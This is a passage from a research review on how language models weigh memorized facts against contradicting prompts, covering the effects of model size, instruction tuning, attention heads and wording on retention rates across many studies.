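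There is little other evidence to settle the matter. *Where Knowledge Collides* found only two notable earlier studies of conflicts within a model's memory, one by Marjanović and colleagues. A better test would use facts that the model states correctly under several wordings, match them by frequency, and vary only how often the training text contradicted them. Made-up biographies would work well for this test.

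### Firm against text, fragile in training

A model that keeps giving a fact when the prompt contradicts it may still lose that fact when developers retrain it. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned, or further trained, four models on false statements, such as that the capital of France is Lyon. They then retested each model on questions about linked facts that it had previously answered correctly.

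About 36% of the checked answers became wrong across the four models. In all four, popular answers became wrong more often than rare ones. An answer's popularity is the number of other facts that share it in a collection of over 430,000 verified Wikipedia facts, and it rises with both Wikipedia mentions and page views. Similar names explained very little of the damage.

These results concern a different kind of change from the evidence on capitals and biographies, so the two don't conflict. A contrary sentence in the prompt leaves the memorized answer intact in the weights, and the model is more likely to give that answer if it was repeated often in training. Fine-tuning changes the weights, including those the model uses for other facts. A popular answer such as Paris belongs to many facts, so fine-tuning may damage it more.

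## Model size

Larger language models usually keep more of their memorized facts when the context contradicts them. This may be because each fact is more entrenched, or only because larger models have memorized more facts.

Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 models with between 124 million and 32 billion weights. The rank correlation between model size and retention was 0.53 for all six kinds of fact together. It was highest for book authors and company founders (0.81 each), followed by athletes' sports (0.80) and company headquarters (0.77), and lowest for capitals (0.48) and official languages (0.43).

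### Knowing more facts or holding them more firmly

Size matters most for the facts that small models tend not to know, which suggests that larger models mainly know more. Recall without contrary text also rose with size, from 13% of all the facts for the smallest Pythia model to 53% for the largest, and from 28% to 64% for Qwen3-Base. If every Pythia model kept the same share of the facts it knew, the largest would still have about four times the retention rate of the smallest.

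Capitals allow a cleaner test because the models with at least 1.4 billion weights recalled at least 85% of them. Dividing retention by recall therefore gives a fairly narrow range for the share of memorized capitals that each model kept.

| Model | Retention rate for capitals | Share of memorized capitals kept |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 39% | 39–46% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 64% | 64–76% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 34% | 34–40% |
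| Pythia-12B | 44% | 44–52% |
| Qwen3-Base-1.7B | 13% | 13–16% |
| Qwen3-Base-4B | 21% | 21–25% |
| Qwen3-Base-8B | 23% | 23–27% |
| Qwen3-Base-14B | 28% | 28–32% |
| Ministral-3 Base-3B | 30% | 30–36% |
| Ministral-3 Base-8B | 43% | 43–50% |
| Ministral-3 Base-14B | 67% | 67–79% |

Greater knowledge can't explain why retention rises with model size in the Ministral-3 and Qwen3-Base families. The smallest Ministral-3 base model kept at most 36% of the capitals it knew, and the largest kept at least 67%. But in Qwen3-Base, the rise in retention between the models with 4 and 14 billion weights came entirely from the rarer countries, since retention fell for the most common ones.

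In 2023, Yu and colleagues tested models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and reported that larger models relied more on memory, first for common countries and then for rarer ones. Fouilhé and colleagues added two larger Pythia models, and both kept fewer memorized capitals than the 2.8-billion-parameter model, where Pythia's retention peaked.

The correlation also differs between families, averaging 0.85 for Qwen3-Base and 0.50 for Pythia across the six kinds of fact. For company headquarters, Pythia's correlation is −0.56, meaning its larger models tended to retain less, but with only seven Pythia models this could easily be chance. For capitals, the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models have a correlation of only 0.14, while every other family has at least 0.82. The low overall correlation for capitals therefore partly reflects differences between families, and doesn't show that size stops mattering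 once a model knows the facts.

Larger models may retain more facts because they interpret the prompt better, not because they hold the facts more firmly. Fouilhé and colleagues also tried the sentence "The capital of Poland is not London". The smallest Pythia model still preferred the city named in the prompt to the true capital in 97% of cases, compared with 9% for the largest. Since the sentence gives no reason to answer "London", the smallest model was probably just repeating a city from the prompt. Its low retention rate is therefore weak evidence of how firmly it held any fact.

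### Context first, memory later

A model's preference between context and memory also changes during pretraining. Kim and colleagues tested saved copies of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They gave each copy false capitals for real countries and used 100 invented countries to check whether it could read an answer from the prompt.

Models of every size first preferred the context, then shifted towards memory as training continued. The largest ended with the strongest preference for memory. By the end of pretraining, Pythia-6.9B gave the memorized capital 87% of the time and the false one 5% of the time.

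As in the biography experiments, the model learned to use the context before it learned to recall facts. Kim and colleagues suggest this is because copying is a general skill. A rule such as "find the earlier mention of this country and repeat the city beside it" works for any country, so every document that repeats a fact gives the model practice. To recall capitals, the model has to learn each one separately and learn how to retrieve it from the country's name. According to Kim and colleagues, size has an effect because larger models learn facts better and so become more confident in them.

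The biography experiments offer some support. A small model that could memorize 50,000 people did not learn to recall facts reliably when the training text covered 100,000 or 200,000, and it continued to rely on the context. Kim and colleagues conclude that the larger numbers exceeded the model's capacity. However, doubling the number of people also halves how often each one appears in a training run of fixed length, so the cause may have been too little repetition rather than too little capacity.

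The 87% retention rate for Pythia-6.9B is far above the 34% that Fouilhé and colleagues found for the same model. The two teams used different prompts and lists of countries, and Kim and colleagues allowed answers of 64 tokens instead of ten. The choice of countries probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since Fouilhé and colleagues found only 65% retention even for the most common tenth. The 53-point gap is larger than the gap between any two Pythia models in the table above, so comparisons between model sizes are only reliable within a single experiment.

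### Examples with flipped labels

An influential experiment seems to show instead that larger models more readily give up what they learned in training. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models classification tasks with 16 examples of each class in the prompt, and reversed the labels. For instance, they labeled positive film reviews "negative" and negative ones "positive", then asked the model to label a new review.

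Because answers were scored against the true labels, a model that ignores the examples with flipped labels should keep its usual accuracy, while one that follows them should fall well below 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing. The average accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with flipped ones. The accuracy of small models changed much less and often stayed above 50%.

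The evidence that size causes this difference is weaker than those figures suggest. OpenAI didn't publish the size of text-davinci-002. The accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model, which has about 175 billion weights, fell only to the level of guessing, and Wei and colleagues counted it as "small" because it behaved like the smaller models. Google's PaLM models are a better comparison because the versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights had the same training data. The lowest accuracy among the base versions was 31%.

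Newer models don't need to be nearly as large. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion weights, using at most eight examples in total. The table shows the accuracy of six of them on film reviews with eight examples.

| Model | Correct labels | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, instruction-tuned | 84.2% | 66.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | 90.7% | 81.6% |
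| Gemma 3 12B, instruction-tuned | 93.1% | 63.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | 90.7% | 55.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 92.5% | 47.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 91.9% | 37.4% |

The base version of Llama 3.1 8B followed the flipped labels more than half the time, although it has less than a twentieth as many weights as the largest GPT-3. Its accuracy was still 78.5% after one flipped example and 66.4% after four, so it shifted toward the flipped labels as the examples accumulated. The Gemma models show no steady trend with size.

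Krishna Kumar nevertheless concludes that models of this size cannot override what their labels mean, because the "semantic override rate" was zero in every test. But this rate counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped one. The two labels always differ, so no model could score above zero.

*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all the models it tested, including two with 1.2 and 1.3 billion weights, could learn flipped labels in tasks that depend on understanding the prompt. A model therefore does not always need to be very large to follow flipped labels, though the models of 2022 may have needed to be.

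Small models can also give up a learned association completely when every example carries the same label. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave six base models eight examples labeled "cat" and then a description of a dog. Five labeled the dog correctly at most 1% of the time, and the sixth 12% of the time. Pythia-1B and Qwen3-8B both scored 0% when all the labels were the same. Liu reports a stronger effect in larger models, measured as the drop from their accuracy with balanced labels. That drop was larger for Qwen3-8B than for Pythia-1B only because Qwen3-8B did better with balanced labels (86% compared with 56%).

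Liu also used nonsense labels such as "foo" and "vex". The models gave these labels most of the probability in many cases and gave "dog" less than 0.2%, which suggests that they were choosing labels from the prompt regardless of their meaning. Such copying can't explain success with flipped labels, where both labels appear in the prompt and the model must match each one to a kind of review.

### How both findings can hold

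Following flipped labels is closer to learning a new rule than to revising a belief. The flipped examples set a convention in which positive reviews are labeled "negative", and a model can adopt it while still believing that a review is positive. In the capitals task, however, the sentence about London contradicts a fact, and the question that follows doesn't make clear whether the model should answer according to the sentence or give the true answer.

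*Task Matters* provides evidence that this difference is important. It varied the task but not the underlying knowledge and found that conflicts between context and memory had little effect on tasks that needed little knowledge, but hurt performance much more on tasks that depended on that knowledge.

Wei and colleagues also gave more evidence, with 32 consistent examples compared with a single unsupported sentence in the capitals prompt. Under Bayes' rule, a larger model could have a stronger prior and also learn more from each example. Suppose a small model starts with odds of 10 to 1 in favor of its learned association, and each example divides those odds by 1.05. A large model starts at 1,000 to 1, but each example divides its odds by 1.5. After one example, the large model is still more resistant, at 667 to 1 compared with 9.5 to 1. After 32, the small model still favors its learned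 association by about 2 to 1, while the large one favors the new rule by more than 400 to 1.

These numbers are invented, but Wei and colleagues did find that larger models gained more from additional examples when the labels were arbitrary words such as "foo" and "bar". A direct test would give the same models both tasks with equal amounts of evidence, but none of these studies did that. Repeating a sentence is no substitute, because the repetition adds no real evidence. When Fouilhé and colleagues printed the false capital twice, every Pythia model preferred it in 85% to 97% of cases, so the second copy removed most of the differences between sizes.

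Another result fits the idea that larger models make better use of context without always deferring to it. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) examined patterns of internal activity that separate true statements from false ones. These patterns changed more over a conversation in the 12- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 models than in the 4-billion-parameter version, perhaps because the smaller model was worse at processing the context.

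*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) tested models on math problems that came with a wrong answer. The models followed it almost 100% of the time at 7 billion parameters, 30% at 14 billion and 1% at 32 billion. They came from different families, so size may not explain all of the difference. The result may also not apply to memorized facts such as the capital of Poland, which a model can't check by working through a problem as it can with math.

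### Commercial models

Developers of the leading commercial models generally don't disclose how many weights the models have, so outside researchers can't calculate the same correlations for them. The available tests show large differences between these models but don't show that size causes them.

*Choosing a Side is not Enough*, published by Luo, Rath and colleagues in November 2026, tested five recent models on questions that all five could answer without help. The researchers then gave the models a document that supported a wrong answer. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their own answers most often. Gemini 3.5 Flash behaved more like the two models with public weights, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Most of the time, the models adopted the document's answer.

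In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) tested somewhat older models on events from before the models' training ended. In the prompt, they warned the model that the passage might be wrong and told it to give the answer it believed.

| Model | Correct without a passage | Adopted the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 78% | 42.7% |
| o4-mini | 62% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 60% | 82.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 53% | 80.8% |
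| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% | 79.9% |

Knowledge explains only part of this pattern. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4.1-mini answered almost the same share of questions without help, but GPT-4.1-mini adopted false answers more than twice as often. It must have adopted them for at least about 70% of the questions it could answer, even if it also did so for every question it couldn't. For o4-mini, that share was at most about 54%. The models differ in their training, and o4-mini reasons before it answers, so either difference could matter more than size.

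DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick have far more weights than any of the 31 models that Fouilhé and colleagues tested, yet they adopted about 80% of the false answers. Extrapolating the upward trend from small open models would therefore predict their behavior poorly. It would also poorly predict the behavior of the commercial models that accepted a single false sentence almost every time in Jeripity Venkata's tests.

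The 31-model study also used raw prompts and limited answers to ten tokens, which differs from ordinary use and left no room for step-by-step reasoning. Rewording the question raised Qwen3-32B's retention rate for capitals from 2% to 95%, a much larger change than size produced in any family. Luo and colleagues suggest comparing successive generations within a family to see whether behavior changes with capability. This comparison would still not isolate size, because developers usually change the training along with the number of weights.

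## Instruction tuning and later training

In instruction tuning, a model learns from example instructions paired with good responses. Many of the examples ask the model to summarize a text or find an answer in it, so we might expect tuning to make a model follow its context more often. Some researchers have found that it does, and others have found the opposite.

Kim and colleagues compared Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B with versions trained on Tulu, a public collection of instructions and responses. When the prompt gave a false capital, tuning lowered the retention rate from 87% to 18% in Pythia and from 55% to 21% in OLMo. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared three newer base models with their developers' instruction-tuned versions. The tuned versions were much less likely to accept a false sentence. The table shows how often each model gave the answer stated in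 the context.

| Model | Tested by | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | Kim and colleagues | 5.3% | 77.7% |
| OLMo-7B | Kim and colleagues | 38.9% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Pandere and colleagues | 67.5% | 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Pandere and colleagues | 64.5% | 22.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Pandere and colleagues | 87.0% | 36.9% |

Fouilhé and colleagues found that later training lowered retention in some models and raised it in others. Across six kinds of fact, it lowered retention by 12.7 percentage points in Qwen3 and by 5.0 points in the reasoning versions of Ministral-3, but raised it by 20.9 points in the instruction-tuned versions of Ministral-3. Individual results varied more. For facts about book authors, retention fell by 59.8 points in Qwen3-8B and rose by 61.6 points in the instruction-tuned Ministral-3-8B.

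### Reliance that rises and then falls

Comparing a model only before and after tuning can miss changes in between. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, trained Llama2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B on Tulu and two similar datasets, and tested them every 50 steps. When they trained Llama2-7B on Tulu, its context-following rate rose from about 30% to 60% early on and then fell to about 35%. They call this rise and fall context-parametric inversion. The model's scores on ordinary benchmarks, including one for reading comprehension, kept improving long after its context-following rate began to fall.

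The tests covered three kinds of conflict with memorized facts. One set of questions came with made-up passages, such as one in which Herat becomes the capital of Afghanistan after an earthquake destroys Kabul in 2030. Another came with altered biographies of 500 real people. The third set asked for a new ending to a famous saying, such as "heavy" instead of "fonder" after "Absence makes the heart grow".

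A model may sometimes be right to follow the context less. The passage about Kabul describes the future, and another makes Johannes Kepler the author of the *Iliad*, so a model that had become better at recognizing fiction might reasonably ignore both. But the same pattern appeared with the sayings, where context-following rose from 40% to 70% and then fell. In that test the user only asks for an unusual ending, so better judgment about false claims can't explain the fall. Telling the model to answer only from the context didn't prevent the decline.

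Goyal and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations for the decline in context-following. The first was that tuning had taught the model more facts that contradicted the test passages, but context-following on capitals still fell after they removed the 5% of examples in Alpaca, one of the tuning collections, that mentioned countries or capitals. The second was that too few examples included a text to read, but context-following still fell when they used only the roughly 30% of Alpaca examples that did. It fell even when they trained the model on SQuAD, a reading test in which every passage contains the answer word for word.

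Goyal and colleagues' own explanation depends on whether the model needs the text to answer. Suppose a training example says that Emmy loved playing the violin and asks which instrument Emmy played. Emmy was not in the model's earlier training data, so the model can only get the answer from the text. They call this example context-critical. An example about Einstein can have the same form and the same answer but be non-context-critical, because the model may have already memorized that he played the violin.

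The balance between the two kinds of example changes during training because an example affects the weights more when the model does badly on it. For a one-token answer, the error is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the right answer. Suppose *p* starts at 0.1 for Emmy and 0.8 for Einstein. The errors are then 0.9 and 0.2, so the Emmy example has more effect, and the model learns to attend to the text. Later, *p* might be 0.99 for Emmy and 0.9 for Einstein. The errors are now 0.01 and 0.1, so the Einstein example has ten times as much effect. The model can do better on that example by relying more on what it already associates with Einstein's name, so its attention shifts from the text back to the name.

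These probabilities are invented, but Goyal and colleagues proved that attention rises and falls in this way in a single-layer model. The proof makes simplifying assumptions, including that at least half the examples are context-critical. Their best evidence from a full-sized model comes from another filtering experiment, in which they removed the quarter of Alpaca examples whose responses the model could predict most easily without the text. With those examples removed, context-following barely fell. A similar filter on SQuAD stopped the fall completely.

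The proof also implies that training can turn an example that requires the text into one the model can answer from memory. After one pass through the data, the model may have memorized which instrument Emmy played, so it no longer needs the text on the next pass.

### Why the studies disagree

The results of Goyal and colleagues are compatible with those of Kim and colleagues. Both teams studied Pythia-6.9B with Tulu and tested it on capitals. But Kim and colleagues tested the model only before and after tuning, so they couldn't have seen a peak in between. Testing Llama2-7B only before and after tuning would have shown a small rise, from 30% to 35%.

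The results for Pythia and the three newer models are harder to reconcile, because each comparison covers a whole course of training and the results are opposite. The experiments differed in several ways.

| | Kim and colleagues | Pandere and colleagues | Fouilhé and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later training | Tulu | The developers' own | The developers' own |
| Prompt after the false sentence | A question | The opening of the same sentence | A question (for capitals) |
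| Facts | Capitals | Mostly athletes' sports | Six kinds |
| Longest answer | 64 tokens | 10 tokens | 10 tokens |

Differences in training clearly matter. The instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of Ministral-3 come from the same base models, and Fouilhé and colleagues gave them the same prompts. Retention on capitals rose by an average of 41.4 points in the instruction-tuned versions and fell by 13.8 points in the reasoning versions. The prompts and the pretraining can't explain that difference. (The ten-token limit might explain a little of it, if the reasoning versions sometimes ran out of space before they reached an answer.)

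In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of each of three base models on about 29,000 examples, one with relevant passages included and one without. They tested both versions on questions whose passages contradicted well-known facts. The versions trained with passages gave the passage's answer more often: 75.1% against 54.1% for Llama 2 7B, 72.3% against 60.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, and 71.0% against 58.2% for Qwen2.5 7B. Goyal and colleagues found that training on examples with passages doesn't stop models from eventually following context less, but their theory implies that examples without passages make the decline worse.

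Training may also have changed between generations of the same model family. Fouilhé et al. and Pandere et al. both used questions about athletes' sports from the ParaConflict collection. Later training changed retention on these questions by only about one point in Qwen3-4B, but in Qwen2.5-3B it lowered context-following by 42 points on a test in which 70% of the questions were about sports.

The wording of the prompt could explain much of the rest. Pandere and colleagues gave the model a false sentence, then repeated it up to the false answer. One of their prompts places the headquarters of Wesco International in Burlington, then repeats the sentence and stops just before the name of the city. A base model continues text, and when a text has started to repeat a sentence, the most likely continuation is the rest of that sentence. Instruction tuning may make a model less likely to repeat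 text, in which case it would answer "Burlington" less often even if it held the true answer, Pittsburgh, no more firmly than before.

The wording of a prompt can greatly change how often a tuned model keeps its memorized answer. Fouilhé and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B a false sentence about a capital, followed by either a question or the opening of the same sentence. The model kept its memorized answer 0% of the time with the question and 71% of the time with the sentence opening. To show that wording explains the disagreement about tuning, researchers would also have to test the base model with both wordings.

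Another candidate is the chat template, which marks the words that come from the user and those that come from the assistant. In *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) hid a sentence in a long, irrelevant text and asked models to find it. Most of the eight tuned models did worse than their base versions when the prompt included the template, and much of the loss disappeared without it. Llama-2-13B-Chat, for example, reproduced 92.1% of the key words with the template and 95.8% without. The template also reduced the models' attention to the user's text.

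This can't explain the results of Pandere and colleagues, who used no template and still found a large drop in context-following. It could have lowered the rates that Goyal and colleagues measured, because they put every question in the template of the collection used for tuning. The effect was only a few points when the task was to find a sentence, but it could be larger when a memorized answer competes with the text. Since people normally use tuned models with a template, tests without one may also give a wrong estimate of how readily these models accept false text in practice.

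Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning makes models more skeptical of short, unsupported claims but not of well-written ones. When they presented each false claim in a coherent passage, the tuned models followed the passage 88% to 99% of the time, almost as often as the base models.

However, their passages also differed from the bare sentences by stating the false answer three to five times instead of once, and by ending with a question and the beginning of an answer. The tuned models might have accepted the claim because of the supporting detail, the repetition or the question. If the question was responsible, this result would be further evidence that the repeated opening caused the apparent skepticism.

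The best explanation at present is that training determines which way a model shifts, while the wording of the prompt affects how large the shift appears and perhaps sometimes reverses it. To test this, researchers could tune one base model on two collections, one with mostly context-critical examples and the other with mostly examples the model can answer from memory. They would save copies throughout training and test them on facts the base model had stated correctly. Each fact would appear in eight prompts, covering every combination of a bare sentence or a coherent passage, a question or a repeated opening, and a chat template or none.

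If wording explains the disagreement, tuning should raise retention when the prompt repeats the sentence's opening and lower it when the prompt asks a question. If the training data explain the disagreement, the two collections should have different effects under every wording. Pythia-6.9B and Tulu would be a good place to start because two of the teams have already used them.

### Memory heads and context heads

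Researchers have also looked inside models to see what tuning changes. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each with several attention heads. A head copies information from earlier words to the current word. GPT-2 XL, for example, has 1,200 heads.

In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) traced how GPT-2 XL and a similar model process a prompt containing the false statement that the capital of France is Rome, followed by a question about the capital. They disabled parts of the model one at a time and measured the effect on the answer. The early layers add information about each word, such as facts associated with France. The middle layers then pass the content of the question to the last position in the prompt, where the model produces its answer. In the later layers, some attention heads, which the paper calls memory heads, bring "Paris"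 to that position from the word "France", while others, called context heads, bring "Rome" from the false statement.

They then removed heads from eight models without retraining. Removing context heads raised the average share of memorized answers from 49.7% to 93.7%, and removing memory heads raised the share of answers from the context from 50.3% to 88.8%. Each model could therefore already give either answer, and a small number of heads largely determined which one it gave.

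The division between the two types of head isn't always clear. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), who introduced ParaConflict in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that influential heads often support both answers, and that the balance depends on the prompt. They studied four heads in Gemma-2b whose removal made the model more likely to accept a bare false sentence. When the false answer came in a coherent passage instead, removing two of those heads made the model less likely to accept it.

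The effects of removing heads aren't additive. With coherent passages, the unmodified model gave the true answer a probability of 0.03. Removing one head raised this to 0.12 and removing three raised it to 0.24, but removing ten raised it only to 0.14. Removing an early head changes the input to later heads, which may then behave differently. A head is therefore a memory head or a context head only for a particular kind of prompt.

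### The same heads after tuning

Tuning could change a model's behavior by making new heads important, which Pandere and colleagues call rewiring, or by changing the influence of the existing ones, which they call gating. They ranked the heads in each base model and its tuned version by how strongly each affected the choice between the two answers, then compared the top heads in the two lists.

The overlap is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of ten that share nine heads, for instance, have an overlap of 9/11, or 0.82. The overlap between base and tuned models was 0.60 to 0.82, whereas the overlap between two random lists would rarely exceed 0.05. The most important connections between components overlapped less, at 0.39 to 0.61, so tuning may have changed how the heads work together more than which heads matter.

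Next, they strengthened or suppressed five context heads or five memory heads in each model and predicted whether context-following would rise or fall. The predictions were correct in all 36 cases (six interventions on each of six models). Several interventions act on the same heads, so this is weaker evidence than 36 independent correct predictions would be. The size of the effects is more convincing. Suppressing five context heads lowered context-following by 31 to 83 points in the base models and by 10 to 34 points in the tuned ones, while suppressing five random heads from the later layers changed it by no more than about three points on average.

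These tests show that the same heads matter before and after tuning, but they don't directly show that a change in the heads' influence caused the change in behavior. Pandere and colleagues scored each head from −1 (memory only) to 1 (context only), and the average score moved by less than 0.05 in every family. Such a small shift could explain the change in behavior if the two answers were close in probability, but tuning might also have changed what the earlier layers pass to these heads. All of the models were small, with 3 to 4 billion weights.

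Gupta and Gupta (2026) tested the causal claim more directly in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*. They started with an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-1.5B and selected 1,089 facts it could state correctly. They recorded the model's internal activity as it answered questions with contradictory context, then computed the average difference in activity between cases where it followed the context and cases where it followed memory. They could then add this difference to the model's activity or subtract it, as in the steering experiments with personas.

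They then trained the model further in nine ways. The most effective was direct preference optimization, which makes a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one. On questions like those in its training, it raised the share of answers that matched the context from 59% to 96%, counting only answers that matched either the context or memory. On the 1,089 facts, which came from a different collection, the share rose only from 56% to 65%. Most of what the model learned about accepting context was therefore specific to one kind of question.

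Adding the difference to the model before this training reproduced 35% of the gain. Subtracting it from the trained model reduced context-following to 43%, compared with 70% after a random change of the same size. However, the subtraction also made the model give neither answer 41% of the time instead of 27%, so part of the drop came from general disruption.

None of the eight heads that mattered most in a conflict was among the top eight for recalling facts with no contrary text. At least seven of these eight conflict heads stayed the same after each kind of training that Gupta and Gupta checked. Disabling the conflict heads reversed the model's preference in 84% of conflict cases but less than 1% of recall cases. This suggests that training can change how the model settles a conflict while leaving most of its recall intact.

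Training doesn't automatically make a model's answers match the context. Gupta and Gupta used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers and learns from the ones that score best, in five of the nine methods. Four of these rewarded good answers to ordinary questions. The basic version clearly improved answers to those questions, but none of the five raised the share of answers that matched the context by more than four percentage points.

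### Acceptance policy and entrenchment

These results make it useful to distinguish a model's entrenchment, the order in which its beliefs give way, from its acceptance policy, which determines how readily it accepts claims in a text. The acceptance policy is like the threshold in credibility-limited revision or the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule.

Suppose a model's prior odds are 1,000 to 1 in favor of Warsaw as the capital of Poland and 20 to 1 in favor of Malabo as the capital of Equatorial Guinea. If it gives a contrary sentence a likelihood ratio of 100, it keeps Warsaw and gives up Malabo. It keeps both if tuning lowers the ratio to 5 and gives up both if tuning raises it to 10,000. The same stored beliefs could therefore produce a retention rate of 0%, 50% or 100%. Warsaw is more entrenched than Malabo in all three cases, but a test with only one strength of evidence would show this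 only in the first.

A low retention rate after tuning is therefore weak evidence that the model's beliefs have become less firm. Kim and colleagues tested this in the small biography model whose training data contained no errors. When they switched off the heads that read from the context, the model's retention rate for the most common people rose from 19.5% to 88%. The answers were already in the weights, but the model normally answered from the context instead.

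They also deliberately changed the acceptance policy by varying the error rate in later training. A model that had learned from biographies with 1% errors became less likely to keep its memorized answers after another 500 steps of training on error-free text about 1,000 people. They then took a model that had never seen errors and added errors to 1%, 5% or 10% of the facts in its later training. It became more likely to keep its memorized answers, especially those it was confident about, and the effect grew with the error rate.

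Kim and colleagues suggest that developers could control how much a model relies on memory by adjusting the number of errors in its later training. A model that searches the open web could be trained with more errors, and one that reads a carefully maintained legal or medical database with fewer. Nobody has shown that this works as neatly in a full-sized model. The adjustment also affects how much the model relies on text in general, so the web-search model would rely less on a true report about Ciudad de la Paz as well as on a false one about London.

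Like the effects of preference training, those of training on examples that contradict the model's memory don't carry over to every kind of conflict. Goyal and colleagues added passages with swapped names to Alpaca, increasing its size by 10%. The model then followed altered biographies more often but was no better at giving famous sayings new endings. Its accuracy on SQuAD, where the passages are true, fell from 76% to 62%.

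A single threshold is therefore too simple to describe an acceptance policy. If tuning only moved the threshold, retention should not rise for some kinds of fact and fall for others. But in the reasoning version of Ministral-3-8B, retention was 32.2 points higher than in the base model for book authors and 17.6 points lower for official languages. Either the threshold varies with the subject or the wording, or training also changed how entrenched some facts are.

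Some training affects stored knowledge. Models that Lee and colleagues trained with passages followed context more often than models trained without them, but did worse when answering from memory. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model memorizes less from its training examples when it can read the answer in a passage. When they trained models on false answers, those trained without passages memorized more of the false answers and forgot more of their original knowledge.

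Researchers could measure the two properties separately by challenging each fact with increasingly strong evidence, before and after tuning, and recording the point at which the model gives it up. If tuning changes only the model's general readiness to accept text, the model should give up every fact on weaker evidence than before, or every fact on stronger evidence, but in the same order. If the order changes, tuning has altered either the entrenchment of particular facts or the model's trust in text about particular subjects. Asking for the facts without contrary text would help distinguish these two cases, since a change in how firmly the model holds a fact should often change how confidently it states it.

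## Wording, evidence and instructions

Two early studies reached opposite conclusions about whether language models still answer from memorized facts when a passage contradicts them. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took passages that answered a question and replaced every mention of the answer with another name. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. Asked whom the United States fought in the First World War, their model still answered "Germany". Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, had ChatGPT write contrary passages from scratch, and the models they tested usually gave the false answer.

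Theories of belief change predict that the ordering of beliefs will stay the same across wordings, and that repeating a claim will add little. The two studies' results fit these predictions only if a fluent passage is stronger evidence than an altered one. If it isn't, whether a model keeps a memorized fact depends on how the contradicting context is worded.

### Swapped names and fluent passages

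Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned T5, a Google model, to answer questions from a passage, and counted only the questions it answered correctly before they replaced the answer in the passage with another name. The version trained on Natural Questions rarely gave the new name more than half the time. It kept the original answer in up to 20% of cases, so answers that matched neither name were usually more common than the original. The version trained on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, kept the original answer in up to 75% of cases.

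Much of this resistance came from the fine-tuning. A search system had supplied the training passages, and some of them lacked the answer, so training rewarded answering from memory. Longpre and colleagues then added passages with swapped names to the training data. They tested the model on new questions whose answers had appeared in training. Among responses that gave either the memorized name or the swapped one, the share giving the memorized name fell from 27.1% to 1.9%.

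Xie and colleagues compared both kinds of passage on the same eight models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. When they altered a sentence to say that London was the American capital and the home of the Washington Monument, ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C." The passages that ChatGPT wrote changed the models' answers more often. One called Néma the capital of the Kingdom of France, cited the government's official website and described a royal palace. When the prompt contained two such passages about a PopQA question, the models kept their memorized answer only 2% to 16% of the time.

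Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to coherence, because swapping a name leaves clues to the original answer, such as the monument. Bad prose is unlikely to be the main cause, since Longpre and colleagues graded a sample of their altered passages and found 84% fluent, compared with 98% of the originals. But the generated passages, unlike the altered ones, also gave reasons to believe the false answer.

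Another experiment by Xie and colleagues suggests that the reasons a passage gives for its answer matter. Given one passage supporting its memorized answer and one contradicting it, ChatGPT chose the contrary answer 56.7% of the time. This fell to 18.8% when they cut the contrary passage down to the bare answer. Cutting down the supporting passage instead barely changed ChatGPT's rate of memorized answers, which went from 42.7% to 43.9%. Bayes' rule can explain the asymmetry if a supporting passage mostly repeats what the model has already memorized.

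Fouilhé and colleagues compared bare false sentences with fluent, coherent passages of about 120 tokens, using six kinds of fact. The passages raised the context-following rate in all 31 models, by a median of 19 points. The rise was largest in the models that had most resisted the bare sentences, such as Qwen3-Base-8B, which went from 39% to 97%. With the passages, all but four models had rates between 90% and 97%. Because such passages override firmly and loosely held facts alike, testing with them reveals little about which facts a model holds more firmly.

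None of this violates extensionality, the AGM postulate that logically equivalent inputs must have the same effect. A passage that cites a government website contains more claims than a bare sentence does, so the two are not logically equivalent.

### The same claim in different words

In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) wrote each of 3,462 false claims in 19 ways, including "Remember that London is the capital of France" and "My brother believes the capital of France is London". They then asked 16 models two yes-no questions, one about the true answer and one about the false one. For each model, they counted only the facts it got right when the prompt contained no claim.

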